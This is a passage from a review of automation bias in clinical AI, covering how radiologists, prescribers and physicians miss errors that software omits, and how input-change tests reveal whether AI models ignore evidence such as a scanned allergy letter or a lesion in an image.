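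The readers were more accurate with the AI. The probability that they ranked a woman with cancer above a woman without it rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Their detection rate rose from 81.7% to 87.2%, though chance could explain that difference (P = 0.06). Reading time hardly changed, at about 30 seconds.

But the radiologists spent that time differently. Their gaze covered 11.1% of the breast without the AI and 9.5% with it, counting everything within 2.5 degrees of a point where their eyes paused. With the AI, they looked at the tumour itself for 5.4 seconds, up from 4.4, but did not reach it any sooner.

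Gommers and colleagues interpret this as a more efficient search, which seems right for the test as a whole. But their averages combine cancers that the AI marked with any that it missed, and paying less attention to the rest of the breast is harmless only if the AI has marked the right place. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that the researchers themselves mentioned the risk of automation bias.

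Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, examined cases where the AI was wrong. Ten readers from the UK's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI, then read the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the AI missed 14 cancers and raised a false alarm for 14 women without cancer. It was right about the other 32 cases, 26 with cancer and 6 without.

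On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six. Experienced readers could often see these cancers, so the images were not simply too hard.

For the 14 healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged, the median share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives an example in which the AI put three marks on a normal mammogram. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when they worked alone, but only two did with the AI. Readers may have taken the marks' low scores, between 10 and 35 out of 100, as a sign that the areas were probably harmless. They may also have dropped suspicions about places that the AI had left unmarked, which would help in a healthy breast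 but do harm in one with an overlooked tumour.

Eye movements changed much less than detection did. When the AI had missed a cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eyes) per second, compared with 0.47 without AI, a difference of less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. Losing that fixation could matter if it would have landed on the tumour, but it seems unlikely to explain the whole fall in detection. Readers may also have looked at some of the tumours and dismissed them because the AI had not marked them. The overall fixation rate is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

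Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' observation that readers' search changed only when the AI was wrong. This observation needs careful interpretation because readers could not know when the AI was wrong, since a missed cancer and a correctly cleared woman can look the same on the screen. The test included only six correctly cleared women, which may be too few to reveal a change.

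The order of the sessions is a more serious weakness. Every reader worked first without the AI and then with it, and found fewer of the overlooked cancers the second time. Memory of the cases is an unlikely cause, because it should have helped. But readers also raised fewer false alarms in the second session, which would happen if they had become more reluctant to recall women for further tests. The AI could have caused that reluctance, or something else could have changed in the six weeks between sessions. The researchers could have separated these explanations by having half the readers start with the AI.

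The sample was also small, with ten readers, one company's software and 14 missed cancers. Hall adds that the readers had little experience with AI. Small samples are common in this field because expert time is expensive. For example, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026), a pilot on chest X-rays, had three readers.

The AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than it would be in a clinic. Researchers have to include many errors to study them, but readers who notice frequent errors may stop trusting the AI, which would make the test understate the problem. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) warns that a high share of cancers may also make readers more vigilant than in routine screening. It recommends treating findings about behaviour as relative effects, not as rates to expect in practice.

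The fall from 71% to 39% therefore doesn't mean that AI makes screening worse overall. Suppose an AI misses one cancer in ten, and radiologists' detection of those cancers falls by 32 points. Their overall detection rate then falls by 3.2 points, which a gain of about 3.6 points on the other 90% of cancers would offset. The Swedish screening trial, where detection rose with AI, is consistent with such a net benefit. But some women are harmed while others benefit, and it is particularly regrettable to miss a tumour that a radiologist would have found alone.

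A wrong statement can sway radiologists even more than a missing mark. Sánchez reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. A supposed AI, actually simulated by the researchers, suggested a rating for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings by inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced radiologists it fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%. These are errors of commission, where radiologists have a stated rating to question, which a missing mark does not give them.

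### What heat maps lead people to notice

A heat map can give people a reason to question wrong advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which Pesapane and colleagues deliberately manipulated the AI's recommendations. When radiologists saw the recommendation first, they followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 readings without a heat map and in 32 of 180 with one. When they saw it only after making their own assessment, the figures were 61 and 31.

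This is good evidence that marks can help as well as mislead. A map centred on an irrelevant spot may make a radiologist doubt the AI's recommendation. But if the AI reports nothing, it may not display a map, and the radiologist gets no such clue.

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested what people learn about an AI system from heat maps, also called saliency maps. Sixty-four people with technical backgrounds saw example photographs in which an image classifier had recognised a cat or a horse, missed one, or reported one that was not there. Half of them also saw heat maps of the examples. Everyone then predicted whether the classifier would recognise the animal in new photographs, and listed features they thought it used and features they thought it ignored.

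Participants who had seen maps gave different accounts of which features they thought the classifier used. Features that a map could highlight, such as ears or legs, made up 83.9% of those they listed, compared with 54.6% for participants who had not seen maps. Participants without maps more often mentioned the background or the colours. These general properties can also affect a classifier, but a map can't easily show them because they don't belong to one spot. The figures are shares of each person's list, so they don't prove that people with maps failed to consider general properties, and Alqaraawi and colleagues leave that question open.

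The maps only slightly improved people's predictions of the classifier's behaviour, from 55.1% correct without maps to 60.7% with them. Participants were especially poor at predicting when the classifier would miss an animal, and the maps of missed animals were almost useless as examples because they usually highlighted very little.

So many participants misunderstood the question about ignored features that the researchers left those answers out of the analysis. The wording may have caused the confusion, but it is also consistent with the wider difficulty people have in thinking about what is absent.

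### When trusting the lack of a mark is reasonable

Someone who relaxes when the software marks nothing is not necessarily making a mistake. If the software is good, the lack of a mark is real evidence that the patient is healthy. Bayes' rule gives its strength. Let *p* be the share of patients who have the disease, *d* the software's detection rate and *f* its false-alarm rate. The chance that an unflagged patient has the disease is then:

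$$P(\text{disease} \mid \text{no flag}) = \frac{(1-d)\,p}{(1-d)\,p + (1-f)(1-p)}$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and software detects it with a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 10% (a specificity of 90%). The software flags 95 of the patients with the disease and misses 5. It also wrongly flags 90 of the 900 patients without the disease and leaves 810 unflagged. So 5 of the 815 unflagged patients have the disease, or about 0.6%, which is about a sixteenth of the original 10% risk. A doctor with a long queue could reasonably spend less time on these patients, unless a missed case would be so harmful that even a 0.6% risk is too high.

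If the software detected only half the cases, 50 of the 860 unflagged patients, or 5.8%, would have the disease, but the screen would still show no marks on their images.

A low risk can also be due mostly to the rarity of the disease rather than to the software. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 mammograms. Over 39 months of follow-up, the AI had a detection rate of 54.1% and a specificity of 94.3%. The study's figures imply that about 17 women in 1,000 had cancer by this measure. Among women whom the AI did not flag, the formula gives about 8 in 1,000, or 0.8%. The lack of a flag therefore only halved the risk, even though the result is close to the 0.6% in the first example. The first human reader had a detection rate of 43.7% in the same test, so many of these cancers were probably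 invisible or not yet present at screening.

The same calculation applies when a radiologist has already noticed a spot. If she thinks it has a 50% chance of being cancer and software with the 95% detection rate does not flag it, her estimate should fall to about 5%. With Google's figures, it should fall only to about 33%. Both results assume that the software performs as well on this spot as it does on average. If the spot's appearance makes it unusually hard for the software to detect, the lack of a flag should lower her estimate by less.

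In the test by Taib and colleagues, a negative result from the AI did not make cancer less likely. The AI missed 14 cancers and correctly cleared 6 healthy women, so 70% of its negative results were wrong, while 67% of all the cases had cancer. The readers couldn't have known this. A reader who assumed that the AI was as accurate as it is in ordinary screening had some reason to discount a faint suspicion, and would have missed cancers as a result.

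Kunar and colleagues set up the opposite situation, in which the lack of a box was informative. Cancer appeared in 20 of the 3,750 unboxed images, or about 0.5%, compared with 2% of all images and 6.4% of those with a box. Volunteers had good reason to expect fewer cancers in unboxed images, but they missed a quarter of the cancers there. Even when it is sensible to put less effort into unmarked images, doing so can lead people to miss many of the few cases that the software overlooks.

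For the woman with pneumonia, the relevant detection rate is the one for allergies recorded only in scanned letters. That rate is zero for software that reads only the allergy field, even if the software catches nearly every allergy that staff have entered correctly. With *d* = 0 and no false alarms, the formula returns *p*, so the lack of an alert should not change the doctor's estimate.

Some clinics could adopt procedures that rely on an AI's negative results. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* (2026) studied a workflow in which eye doctors do not review images that the AI clears, so nobody would catch its misses. The detection rate fell for diabetic retinopathy and age-related macular degeneration, but not for a blocked retinal vein. A more cautious threshold recovered some of the loss for diabetic retinopathy with little extra work. It recovered little for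 macular degeneration, even though doctors had to review many more images. A "clear" result therefore deserves more trust for some diseases than for others.

### AI omission trust

Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, propose the term "AI omission trust" for the tendency to treat a missing alert or a low-risk result as positive evidence that a patient is safe, regardless of how often the system misses things. They derive this hypothesis about why people fail to act from existing theory and state that nobody has validated it yet.

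Karraz and Shahin begin with signal detection theory, which describes how people decide whether a signal is present. The more someone trusts a detector, the more they infer when it finds nothing, so a system with a good record could become more dangerous on the rare occasions when it misses something. Time pressure adds to the danger, because a busy clinician may take a clear result as permission to stop looking. They also argue that the resulting harm is hard to trace. If a doctor follows a wrong recommendation, the record contains that recommendation. If the system flagged nothing, an incident report may show only that the doctor missed the diagnosis.

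They say this differs from automation bias, which they define as over-reliance on a recommendation that is present. That definition leaves out the omission form that Lyell and colleagues include, so much of the supposed difference comes from the definition. Their own account also blurs the boundary, because a low-risk score is an output that a doctor can question and a computer can log.

Overlooking something is an error, and AI omission trust is a belief that might cause it. A tired doctor could make the same error without holding that belief, for example by waiting for alerts out of habit and never thinking about what their absence means.

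Karraz and Shahin also predict that remedies for automation bias won't work here. In their example, a radiology department requires an independent assessment before the radiologist sees what the AI has flagged. They argue that nothing triggers this step when the AI flags nothing. But a radiologist who doesn't know whether there is a flag would have to make the assessment in every case, including those the AI has cleared. The prediction holds only if the department limits the rule to flagged cases, and then requiring an assessment would reveal that the AI had flagged something.

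The claim that people trust a clear result regardless of the miss rate is easier to test. Researchers could tell different groups that a system misses 5%, 20% or 50% of cases, show them the same unflagged images, and record how long they search and how likely they think disease is. People who roughly follow Bayes' rule would search longer and give higher estimates as the stated miss rate rose. Under AI omission trust, search times and estimates would change little. If people gave sensible estimates but still stopped searching early, habit or fatigue would explain this better than misplaced belief.

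There is some reason to doubt the strong version of the hypothesis. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), from Kunar's research group, cites several experiments in which people's over-reliance on CAD was affected by what they were told about it and how it presented its marks. If that holds for clinicians, their trust in a clear result can be at least partly corrected.

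## When reviewers check prescriptions, drafts and advice

A radiologist reading a mammogram has the whole image in front of her, so she may notice a tumour that the software missed. The doctor checking the amoxicillin prescription will see the penicillin letter only after deciding to open the scanned documents, because it is stored separately. Other checks depend on facts that aren't in the patient's record, such as whether two drugs interact, and a doctor who doesn't know them must look them up.

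Newer software may make such look-ups rarer. *When Silence Signals Safety* (2026), an editorial on AI in prescription checking, describes systems that choose which orders a pharmacist should review first and hold back alerts they rate as low-risk. Staff may then assume that an order without an alert has been confirmed as correct.

### Prescribing with faulty alerts

Lyell and colleagues asked 120 Australian students in the last two years of medical school to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Each scenario gave a short history and a list of three or eight medicines. Exactly one medicine on each list was wrong for that patient, for example because of the dose or an interaction with another drug. A pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant. The students could open a standard drug reference from the same screen.

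In three scenarios, the software correctly warned about the dangerous medicine. In another three, it missed the dangerous medicine and falsely warned about a safe one. In the remaining three, the alerts were off, and the students knew it. The researchers had told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but sometimes wrong, and that they should always check the reference.

Students made an omission error if they prescribed the dangerous medicine without correcting it. Reducing a harmful dose to a safe one counted as a correction. They made a commission error if they left out a safe medicine because of a false alert. This is called commission, even though the student left something out, because the mistake was accepting the false alert.

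| Alerts | Prescribed the dangerous medicine | Left out the safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Incorrect | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Compared with no alerts, incorrect alerts raised omission errors by 33.3 percentage points in the short scenarios, 26.7 in the long ones, and 24.5 in short scenarios where the researchers interrupted the students with another task. Commission errors rose by 65.8, 51.7 and 53.5 points, in the same order. Neither the interruptions nor the longer lists clearly changed the effect of the incorrect alerts. The longer lists may not have been hard enough to matter, because students without alerts missed about half the errors on lists of either length.

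Correct alerts helped a great deal. On these figures, alert software would reduce the total number of missed errors if it caught more than about four in ten errors.

The experiment has a weakness as a test of neglected evidence, because whenever the software failed to warn about the dangerous medicine, it also gave a false warning about another one. These scenarios resemble the mammograms on which Kunar and colleagues put a box in the wrong place, rather than those with no box. A student who had dealt with the false alert may have thought the problem was solved. The results don't show how many errors students would have missed if the software had given no alert.

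The participants were also inexperienced, and only 5.8% had any training in electronic prescribing. Their mistakes harmed nobody. Experienced doctors might catch more errors from memory, but they would also have less time than the students, who had no deadline.

### Who looked things up

The simulated system logged every time a student opened the drug reference. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) used this log in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* to see whether students had looked up the medicines that mattered. They left out the interrupted scenarios, so their totals differ slightly from those above.

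| Medicine and alert | Students who looked it up | Error rate if they did | Error rate if they did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, alerts off | 47.1% | 35.4% | 57.5% |
| Dangerous, alert missing | 15.4% | 45.9% | 82.8% |
| Safe, false alert | 48.9% | 45.9% | 82.8% |

The matching error rates in the last two rows are a coincidence, as they come from different numbers of students. The look-up rates are more informative. With the same faulty software, students looked up about half of the medicines it had wrongly flagged, but fewer than one in six of the dangerous ones it had missed, where they had no alert to show them which page to open.

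Fewer look-ups can't easily explain the whole rise in missed errors. Suppose the incorrect alerts had stopped students from opening the reference but had changed nothing else. Applying the error rates from the first row to the lower look-up rate gives

$$0.154 \times 35.4\% + 0.846 \times 57.5\% \approx 54\%,$$

whereas students actually missed 77% of the errors in these scenarios. They seem to have relied less on their own knowledge too. With the alerts off, 42.5% of those who did not look up the dangerous medicine still caught the error. With the alerts on but no warning about that medicine, only 17.2% did. The calculation is rough, because the students who stopped looking may have been the ones who most needed to.

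Lyell and colleagues think it very likely that looking things up less caused students to miss more errors. That is plausible, but part of the link could arise because students who already suspect a medicine are more likely to open its page. The researchers did not assign anyone to use the reference, so the log can't separate these two explanations.

When the alerts were incorrect, almost half of the students who looked up the missed medicine prescribed it anyway. Research on aviation and industrial control has found the same "looking but not seeing", in which people have the necessary information on screen but do not take it in. The students also spent less of their time on the reference when they had alerts, with 26.6% under incorrect alerts and 18.2% under correct ones, compared with 34% when the alerts were off. Requiring doctors to open the allergy letter would therefore help only if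 they also read it properly.

### What earlier studies add

Automation bias was well known before these experiments. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 studies from medicine and other fields. Decision support improved overall performance in most studies, but incorrect advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This is a relative increase, so a risk of 50% would become 63%. By the same measure, incorrect alerts raised the students' risk of prescribing the dangerous medicine by 58%.

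The review can't show whether people handle missing alerts worse than false ones, because its 26% figure combines the two. Medical studies from before the prescribing experiment are also a poor basis for comparing them. According to Lyell and colleagues, the evidence on omission errors came from software that marks mammograms, while the evidence on commission errors came from software that interprets heart tracings and from questions about clinical cases. Any difference between the two types of error could therefore have come from the tasks.

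### Drafted replies to patients

Some health systems now use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, which doctors then edit and send. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well this review works with 20 primary care physicians around Baltimore and Washington (summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*). Each physician handled 18 patient messages with AI-generated drafts. Four of the drafts contained planted errors, two of which were omissions that could harm the patient.

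On average, the 20 physicians failed to correct 66.6% of the four faulty drafts, and only one dealt with all four. Yet in a survey, 90% of them agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

Physicians missed the omissions hardly any more often than the false statements. At least 13 physicians missed each of the four faulty drafts, for a total of at least 52 misses. The average miss rate of 66.6% comes to about 53 misses out of a possible 80, so the four counts can have differed by only one or two physicians.

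The study included only two errors of each type, so it is weak evidence that omissions and false statements are equally hard to find in general. One obvious falsehood or one subtle omission could have changed the result. The study had no group who wrote replies without drafts, so some of the missed omissions may have had nothing to do with AI. The results also don't include a false-alarm rate for the 14 sound drafts.

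### What AI advice leaves out

In the studies described so far, researchers planted the omissions. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI systems make omissions unprompted. Its benchmark, NOHARM, uses 100 cases based on written questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. The current version, from 2026, focuses on 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The figures here are from that version and differ from those in older accounts of the benchmark.

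For each case, the researchers listed things a doctor might do, such as order a test, start a drug or arrange a follow-up visit. Three physicians independently rated every action from 1 to 9. Advice should include any action that scores 7 or more, and leaving one out counts as an omission. It should not include any action that scores 3 or less, and recommending one counts as an error of commission. Scores at the ends of the scale indicate the most severe harm, but an error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. A language model compares each answer with the list. Its verdicts agreed with those of physicians about as closely as the physicians agreed with each other.

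The answers contained potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of those errors. Doing nothing would have been worse, with potential for severe harm in 37% of cases.

The share of omissions depends partly on the scoring. The grader was strict and often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may not have treated as part of the question. General-purpose models also did better when the prompt asked for a complete answer, so they could have given some of the missing advice. Wu and colleagues accept that some omissions may be less a model error than a danger to doctors who treat the answer as complete.

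A missing recommendation also doesn't prove that the system ignored something in the record. Suppose the pneumonia tool fails to say that the woman should come back if her breathing gets worse. That is a system omission, but the advice applies to almost anyone with pneumonia and doesn't depend on any particular entry in her record.

Evidence can also change an answer, but by too little, as in one of the benchmark's own examples. A 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wants to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the weaker answer, advised going ahead with protective drugs and a slower infusion. It described the reaction as severe and recommended these precautions because of it.

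The researchers also wrote ten variants of each case, changing details that should not affect the advice. Every model did worse on these variants. If an irrelevant detail can make a recommendation disappear, then a recommendation missing from one answer is a poor guide to which evidence the model used. To find out which evidence it used, a reviewer would have to change the relevant evidence itself.

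### When doctors leave out good advice

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study of how doctors use such advice. They recruited 101 generalist physicians in the United States, and each wrote management plans for six cases. For two cases they could use ordinary references and the internet but no AI, for two they could consult GPT-5.4, and for two they could use any resource. The researchers scored the plans with the same lists they had used for the AI systems.

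The physicians wrote better plans when they had access to AI, but they often left out appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. Adding all of its recommendations would have raised their plans' scores above those of the AI's own answers, because the physicians had included useful actions that the AI had missed.

This is almost the reverse of automation bias, because the physician had the missing item on screen and did not use it. Some omissions may have been deliberate, since a doctor can disagree with a suggestion or think it too obvious to write down. Others may have happened because the physician only glanced at a long answer. Physicians who used the AI sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case, although those who sent more did no better.

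The trial therefore provides little evidence about how well people notice what an AI system has left out. Testing this would require recording which AI omissions each physician had a chance to correct, and comparing their plans with those of physicians who had not seen the AI's answer.

### Are omissions harder to find than false statements?

In the prescribing experiment, students who received incorrect alerts made omission errors in 77.8% of scenarios and commission errors in 64.3%, which suggests that omissions are harder to catch. That difference was statistically significant only in the interrupted scenarios. The order reverses when each error rate is compared with the rate without alerts, since commission errors rose by 56.9 percentage points and omission errors by 28.7.

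These comparisons conflict because the students' accuracy without alerts was much lower for dangerous medicines than for safe ones. They correctly avoided 50.9% of the dangerous medicines and correctly prescribed 92.6% of the safe ones, so incorrect alerts could reverse a larger share of the decisions about safe medicines. A fairer measure is the share of correct decisions that incorrect alerts turned into wrong ones. With incorrect alerts, students avoided only 22.2% of the dangerous medicines, a loss of 56%, and prescribed only 35.7% of the safe ones, a loss of 61%. By this measure the two types of error are about equally hard to resist, which fits the result for the patient messages.

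So the evidence does not support a general rule that people miss omissions more often, but it suggests that people fail to catch the two types of error for different reasons. The students often investigated a false alert and accepted it anyway, but they rarely investigated when an alert was missing.

How much a false statement helps the reviewer also depends on how it appears. An alert interrupts the doctor and requires a response. A false sentence in a fluent draft looks like every other sentence, so it may be no easier to notice than a gap. Some omissions are also easier to notice than others. A doctor may realise that a reply about chest pain fails to mention emergency care, because the patient's message mentions the pain. But she can't discover that an allergy letter went unread by rereading the prescription.

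Even if reviewers catch omissions and harmful recommendations equally well, more omissions may reach patients because AI systems make more of them. At the NOHARM proportions, 100 severe errors would include 80 omissions and 20 harmful recommendations. If doctors caught a third of each, as the physicians did with the drafted messages, about 53 omissions and 13 harmful recommendations would get through.

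## Testing for neglect by changing the input

In an input-change test, a tester deletes, alters, moves or adds a piece of evidence to see whether the output changes. Running the pneumonia tool again without the allergy letter is one example. Leave-one-out scores also come from deleting inputs, but software does this for every input, whether or not it should matter. An input-change tester starts with evidence that should change the answer, so an unchanged answer is a reason for concern.

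### The procedure

Testers choose a piece of evidence and ask experts how it should affect the answer. They should do this before the first run, so that the tool's behaviour doesn't influence the standard. For the woman with pneumonia, the standard comes from the guidance, under which the tool should never recommend amoxicillin when a severe penicillin allergy is on record.

Experts often expect new evidence to shift a judgment rather than completely reverse it. The Script Concordance Test, an exam format from medical education, measures that shift. A panel of experts rates how much a new finding makes a possible diagnosis more or less likely, on a scale from −2 to +2. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) describes a study by McCoy and colleagues that gave 750 such items to ten models. The models chose the extreme ratings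 too often and the neutral one too rarely. Models can therefore overreact to evidence as well as neglect it, and a test that accepts any change as a pass would miss the overreactions.

The testers then change only the input. They can delete the letter, move it to the top of the record, or add it to the record of a patient who had no such letter. They can also reverse its meaning, for example by replacing it with a note that the woman took penicillin without a reaction.

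Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so testers run each version many times. They also make an edit that should not matter, such as changing a hospital's telephone number, to measure how much the output changes after any edit.

The effect of a piece of evidence $e$ on an output $y$ is a difference between two probabilities:

$$\Delta = P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x_{-e})$$

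Here $x$ is the full record and $x_{-e}$ is the same record without $e$. Testers estimate each probability as the share of runs that produce $y$, then compare $\Delta$ with the change the experts required.

### The allergy letter in sixty runs

Suppose the testers run the pneumonia tool 20 times on each of three versions of the woman's record.

| Version of the record | Runs that recommend amoxicillin | Change from no letter |
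|---|---|---|
| No letter | 20 of 20 | – |
| Scanned letter | 19 of 20 | −0.05 |
| Allergy typed at the top | 2 of 20 | −0.90 |

The experts required a change of −1, from always recommending amoxicillin to never recommending it. The scanned letter produced a change of −0.05, which may be chance. If the letter had no effect and one run in 40 happened to go differently, that run would be equally likely to be in either group. Twenty runs can't exclude a small effect, because a tool that recommended amoxicillin 80% of the time would still do so in 19 or more of 20 runs about 7% of the time. But even an effect of that size would be much smaller than the change the experts required.

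The typed version shows that the tool can connect a penicillin allergy with amoxicillin and choose another drug, so the problem isn't missing medical knowledge. The tool may be unable to open scans, may misread them, or may receive the text but make little use of it because it is so far down the record.

These runs can't separate those explanations, because the typed version changed the format, the position and probably the wording. The testers could next type out the letter word for word and put it where the scan was. If amoxicillin again fell to 2 of 20, the scan would be the problem. If it stayed near 19, the problem would be the position or wording. A log of the text that reached the model would also show whether the letter arrived.

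The 2 remaining runs also matter because a doctor normally sees only one run. Even with the allergy at the top of the record, the system would recommend a drug that could kill the patient in one in ten cases like hers.

The typed version resembles an experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which most of the errors disappeared when the allergy list was repeated at the end of the prompt. However, they included only cases that had failed on the original run, and some failures happen by chance and would disappear on a second try. Rerunning the original prompts without the repeated list would show how many errors disappear by chance.

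### Deleting evidence in fact-checking

Researchers in automated fact-checking developed much of this method before current language models existed. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) trained three models to decide whether a passage supported a claim, refuted it, or did not contain enough information. They then deleted whole sentences from the passages, or parts of sentences that could be removed while keeping the sentence grammatical. For example, if the claim was that a man "heavily revised" a screenplay, they could delete "heavily" from the evidence.

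They used only cases that all three models had answered correctly before the deletion. Three trained annotators then read each shortened passage and judged whether it was still enough to settle the claim. The annotators agreed well, at 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

In 1,000 cases, all three models classified the shortened passage as sufficient, but the annotators disagreed in 430. They disagreed more often when a whole sentence had been deleted (275 of 400 cases) than after a smaller deletion (155 of 600). In another 1,000 cases, all three models classified the shortened passage as insufficient, and the annotators agreed in 972. An unchanged answer was therefore weak evidence that the deleted text had not mattered, although a changed answer was strong evidence that it had.

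Models detected a missing adverb such as "heavily" least often (21% of the time) and a missing date most often (63%). Atanasova and colleagues suspect that the models answered from patterns in the claims or from facts learned in training. These models were small by today's standards, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

The annotators also recorded why a deletion had no effect. In 46 of the 1,000 unchanged cases, the rest of the passage repeated the deleted fact. Without these records, a tester would have counted those cases as neglect, even though the models still had the evidence.

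### Unchanged answers that do not show neglect

Repetition is a bigger problem in medical records, where staff copy the same facts from note to note. *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?* (2026) illustrates this with four patient descriptions written by its author. Deleting the most telling clause from a description of psoriasis cut the model's probability for that diagnosis from above 99.99% to 0.12%. In descriptions of asthma and malaria, deleting any single clause changed the probability by at most 0.02 percentage points, because the remaining clauses were enough to support the diagnosis, as with the two documents about the same allergy.

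Testers can partly remedy this by deleting a group of items together, such as every passage that mentions the allergy. They can then put the passages back one at a time to see which ones the tool can use alone.

Researchers often delete a whole type of information from the input. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes an AI system that diagnosed patients from hospital charts, and reports tests in which each final chart was rebuilt without one source at a time. In 37 cases of pancreatitis, removing two blood tests for pancreatic enzymes lowered accuracy by 54.1 percentage points, while removing any other source changed nothing. Across all diseases, removing the physical examination changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points. The system may have neglected the examination, or the scans may have already confirmed what the examination suggested.

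*EarlyDx* (2026), a test of diagnosis at hospital admission, found that removing X-ray and scan reports harmed the diagnosis of fractures most, as expected. It cautions that this result measures how much one trained model relies on the reports, and that a model trained without them might learn to use other information instead.

Correlated findings cause a similar difficulty. If testers delete the woman's temperature, her record may still contain an order for paracetamol and a nurse's note about sweating, from which a model can infer a fever. Deleting those too removes more than the temperature, but leaving them creates a record in which someone treated a fever that nobody measured.

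The effect of a piece of evidence can also depend on what else is in the record. Suppose the record contains both the allergy letter and a later note that the woman tolerated a test dose. Deleting the letter changes nothing, because the note supersedes it. To learn whether the tool can use the letter at all, testers must delete the letter from a record that lacks the note.

Testing every combination takes too many runs. For a record with 400 entries, testing each single deletion 20 times takes 8,000 runs, and testing each pair 20 times takes about 1.6 million. Small effects require even more runs per version. To detect a ten-point change in a recommendation that the tool makes about half the time, testers need nearly 400 runs of each version. In practice, they have to rely on experts to choose a few important items, and they will miss neglect of anything the experts didn't think of.

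### Removing and replacing images

Many recent tests use questions about medical images, because an image is easy to remove. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 answered 66% correctly with the image and 38% without it. Guessing among the five options would give 20%. The options provided clues. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without the image fell to 20%.

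GPT-5 therefore got some of these questions right for reasons unrelated to the picture. But it scored 29 points higher with pictures, and its correct answers without them don't prove that it ignored the pictures it received. A model may behave differently when the image is there.

A crude replacement can also mislead. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a chest X-ray showed a certain finding, then replaced the X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat. Three models that made some use of real X-rays answered "no" to these replacements whenever they answered. Many of their answers changed, but only because the input was no longer an X-ray.

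The researchers therefore also used real X-rays from other patients. One replacement had the same correct answer as the original, and the other had the opposite answer. A model that uses the image should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

| Model | Correct answers that changed, opposite finding | Correct answers that changed, same finding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6% | 22.3% |
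| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 25.7% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0% | 13.6% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

Mistral's answers changed almost as often when the finding stayed the same as when it reversed, so they did not follow the finding. Without the same-finding swap, its 15.0% could have been mistaken for limited use of the image. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. Gemma used the image, but it kept nearly half of its correct answers when the correct answer reversed.

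This did not show up in ordinary accuracy scores. On a set of questions where the finding was always present, a language model that received no images scored 91.8% because it answered "yes" to nearly everything. Some of the unchanged answers may be due to difficult images or faulty labels, since two radiologists who read 200 of the cases scored 86% and 82%. All eight systems in the study were openly available, and none was among the strongest commercial models.

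### Erasing a single finding

Swapping the whole X-ray changes the patient's bones, heart and lungs along with the finding. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, made a much narrower change. They took 219 images that showed a lesion, such as a polyp in the bowel or a tumour in the brain, and used software to fill in the lesion with plausible tissue. Because editing can leave traces, they also made a control version of each image, in which the same software filled in an area of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion intact. They measured the effect as

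$$P(\text{not reported} \mid \text{lesion erased}) - P(\text{not reported} \mid \text{other area erased}),$$

where "not reported" means that the model answered "absent" or referred the case to someone else. This is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer, and also for one that reacts to any sign of editing. A model that always followed the lesion would score 1.

Nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and a Gemini 4 model, scored between 0.27 and 0.47. They answered 83% to 89% of the questions about visible lesions correctly, but still reported a finding on 41% to 62% of the images with the lesion removed. None of them reported a finding on a plain grey image, so something in the rest of the picture, and not the question alone, must have led to those answers.

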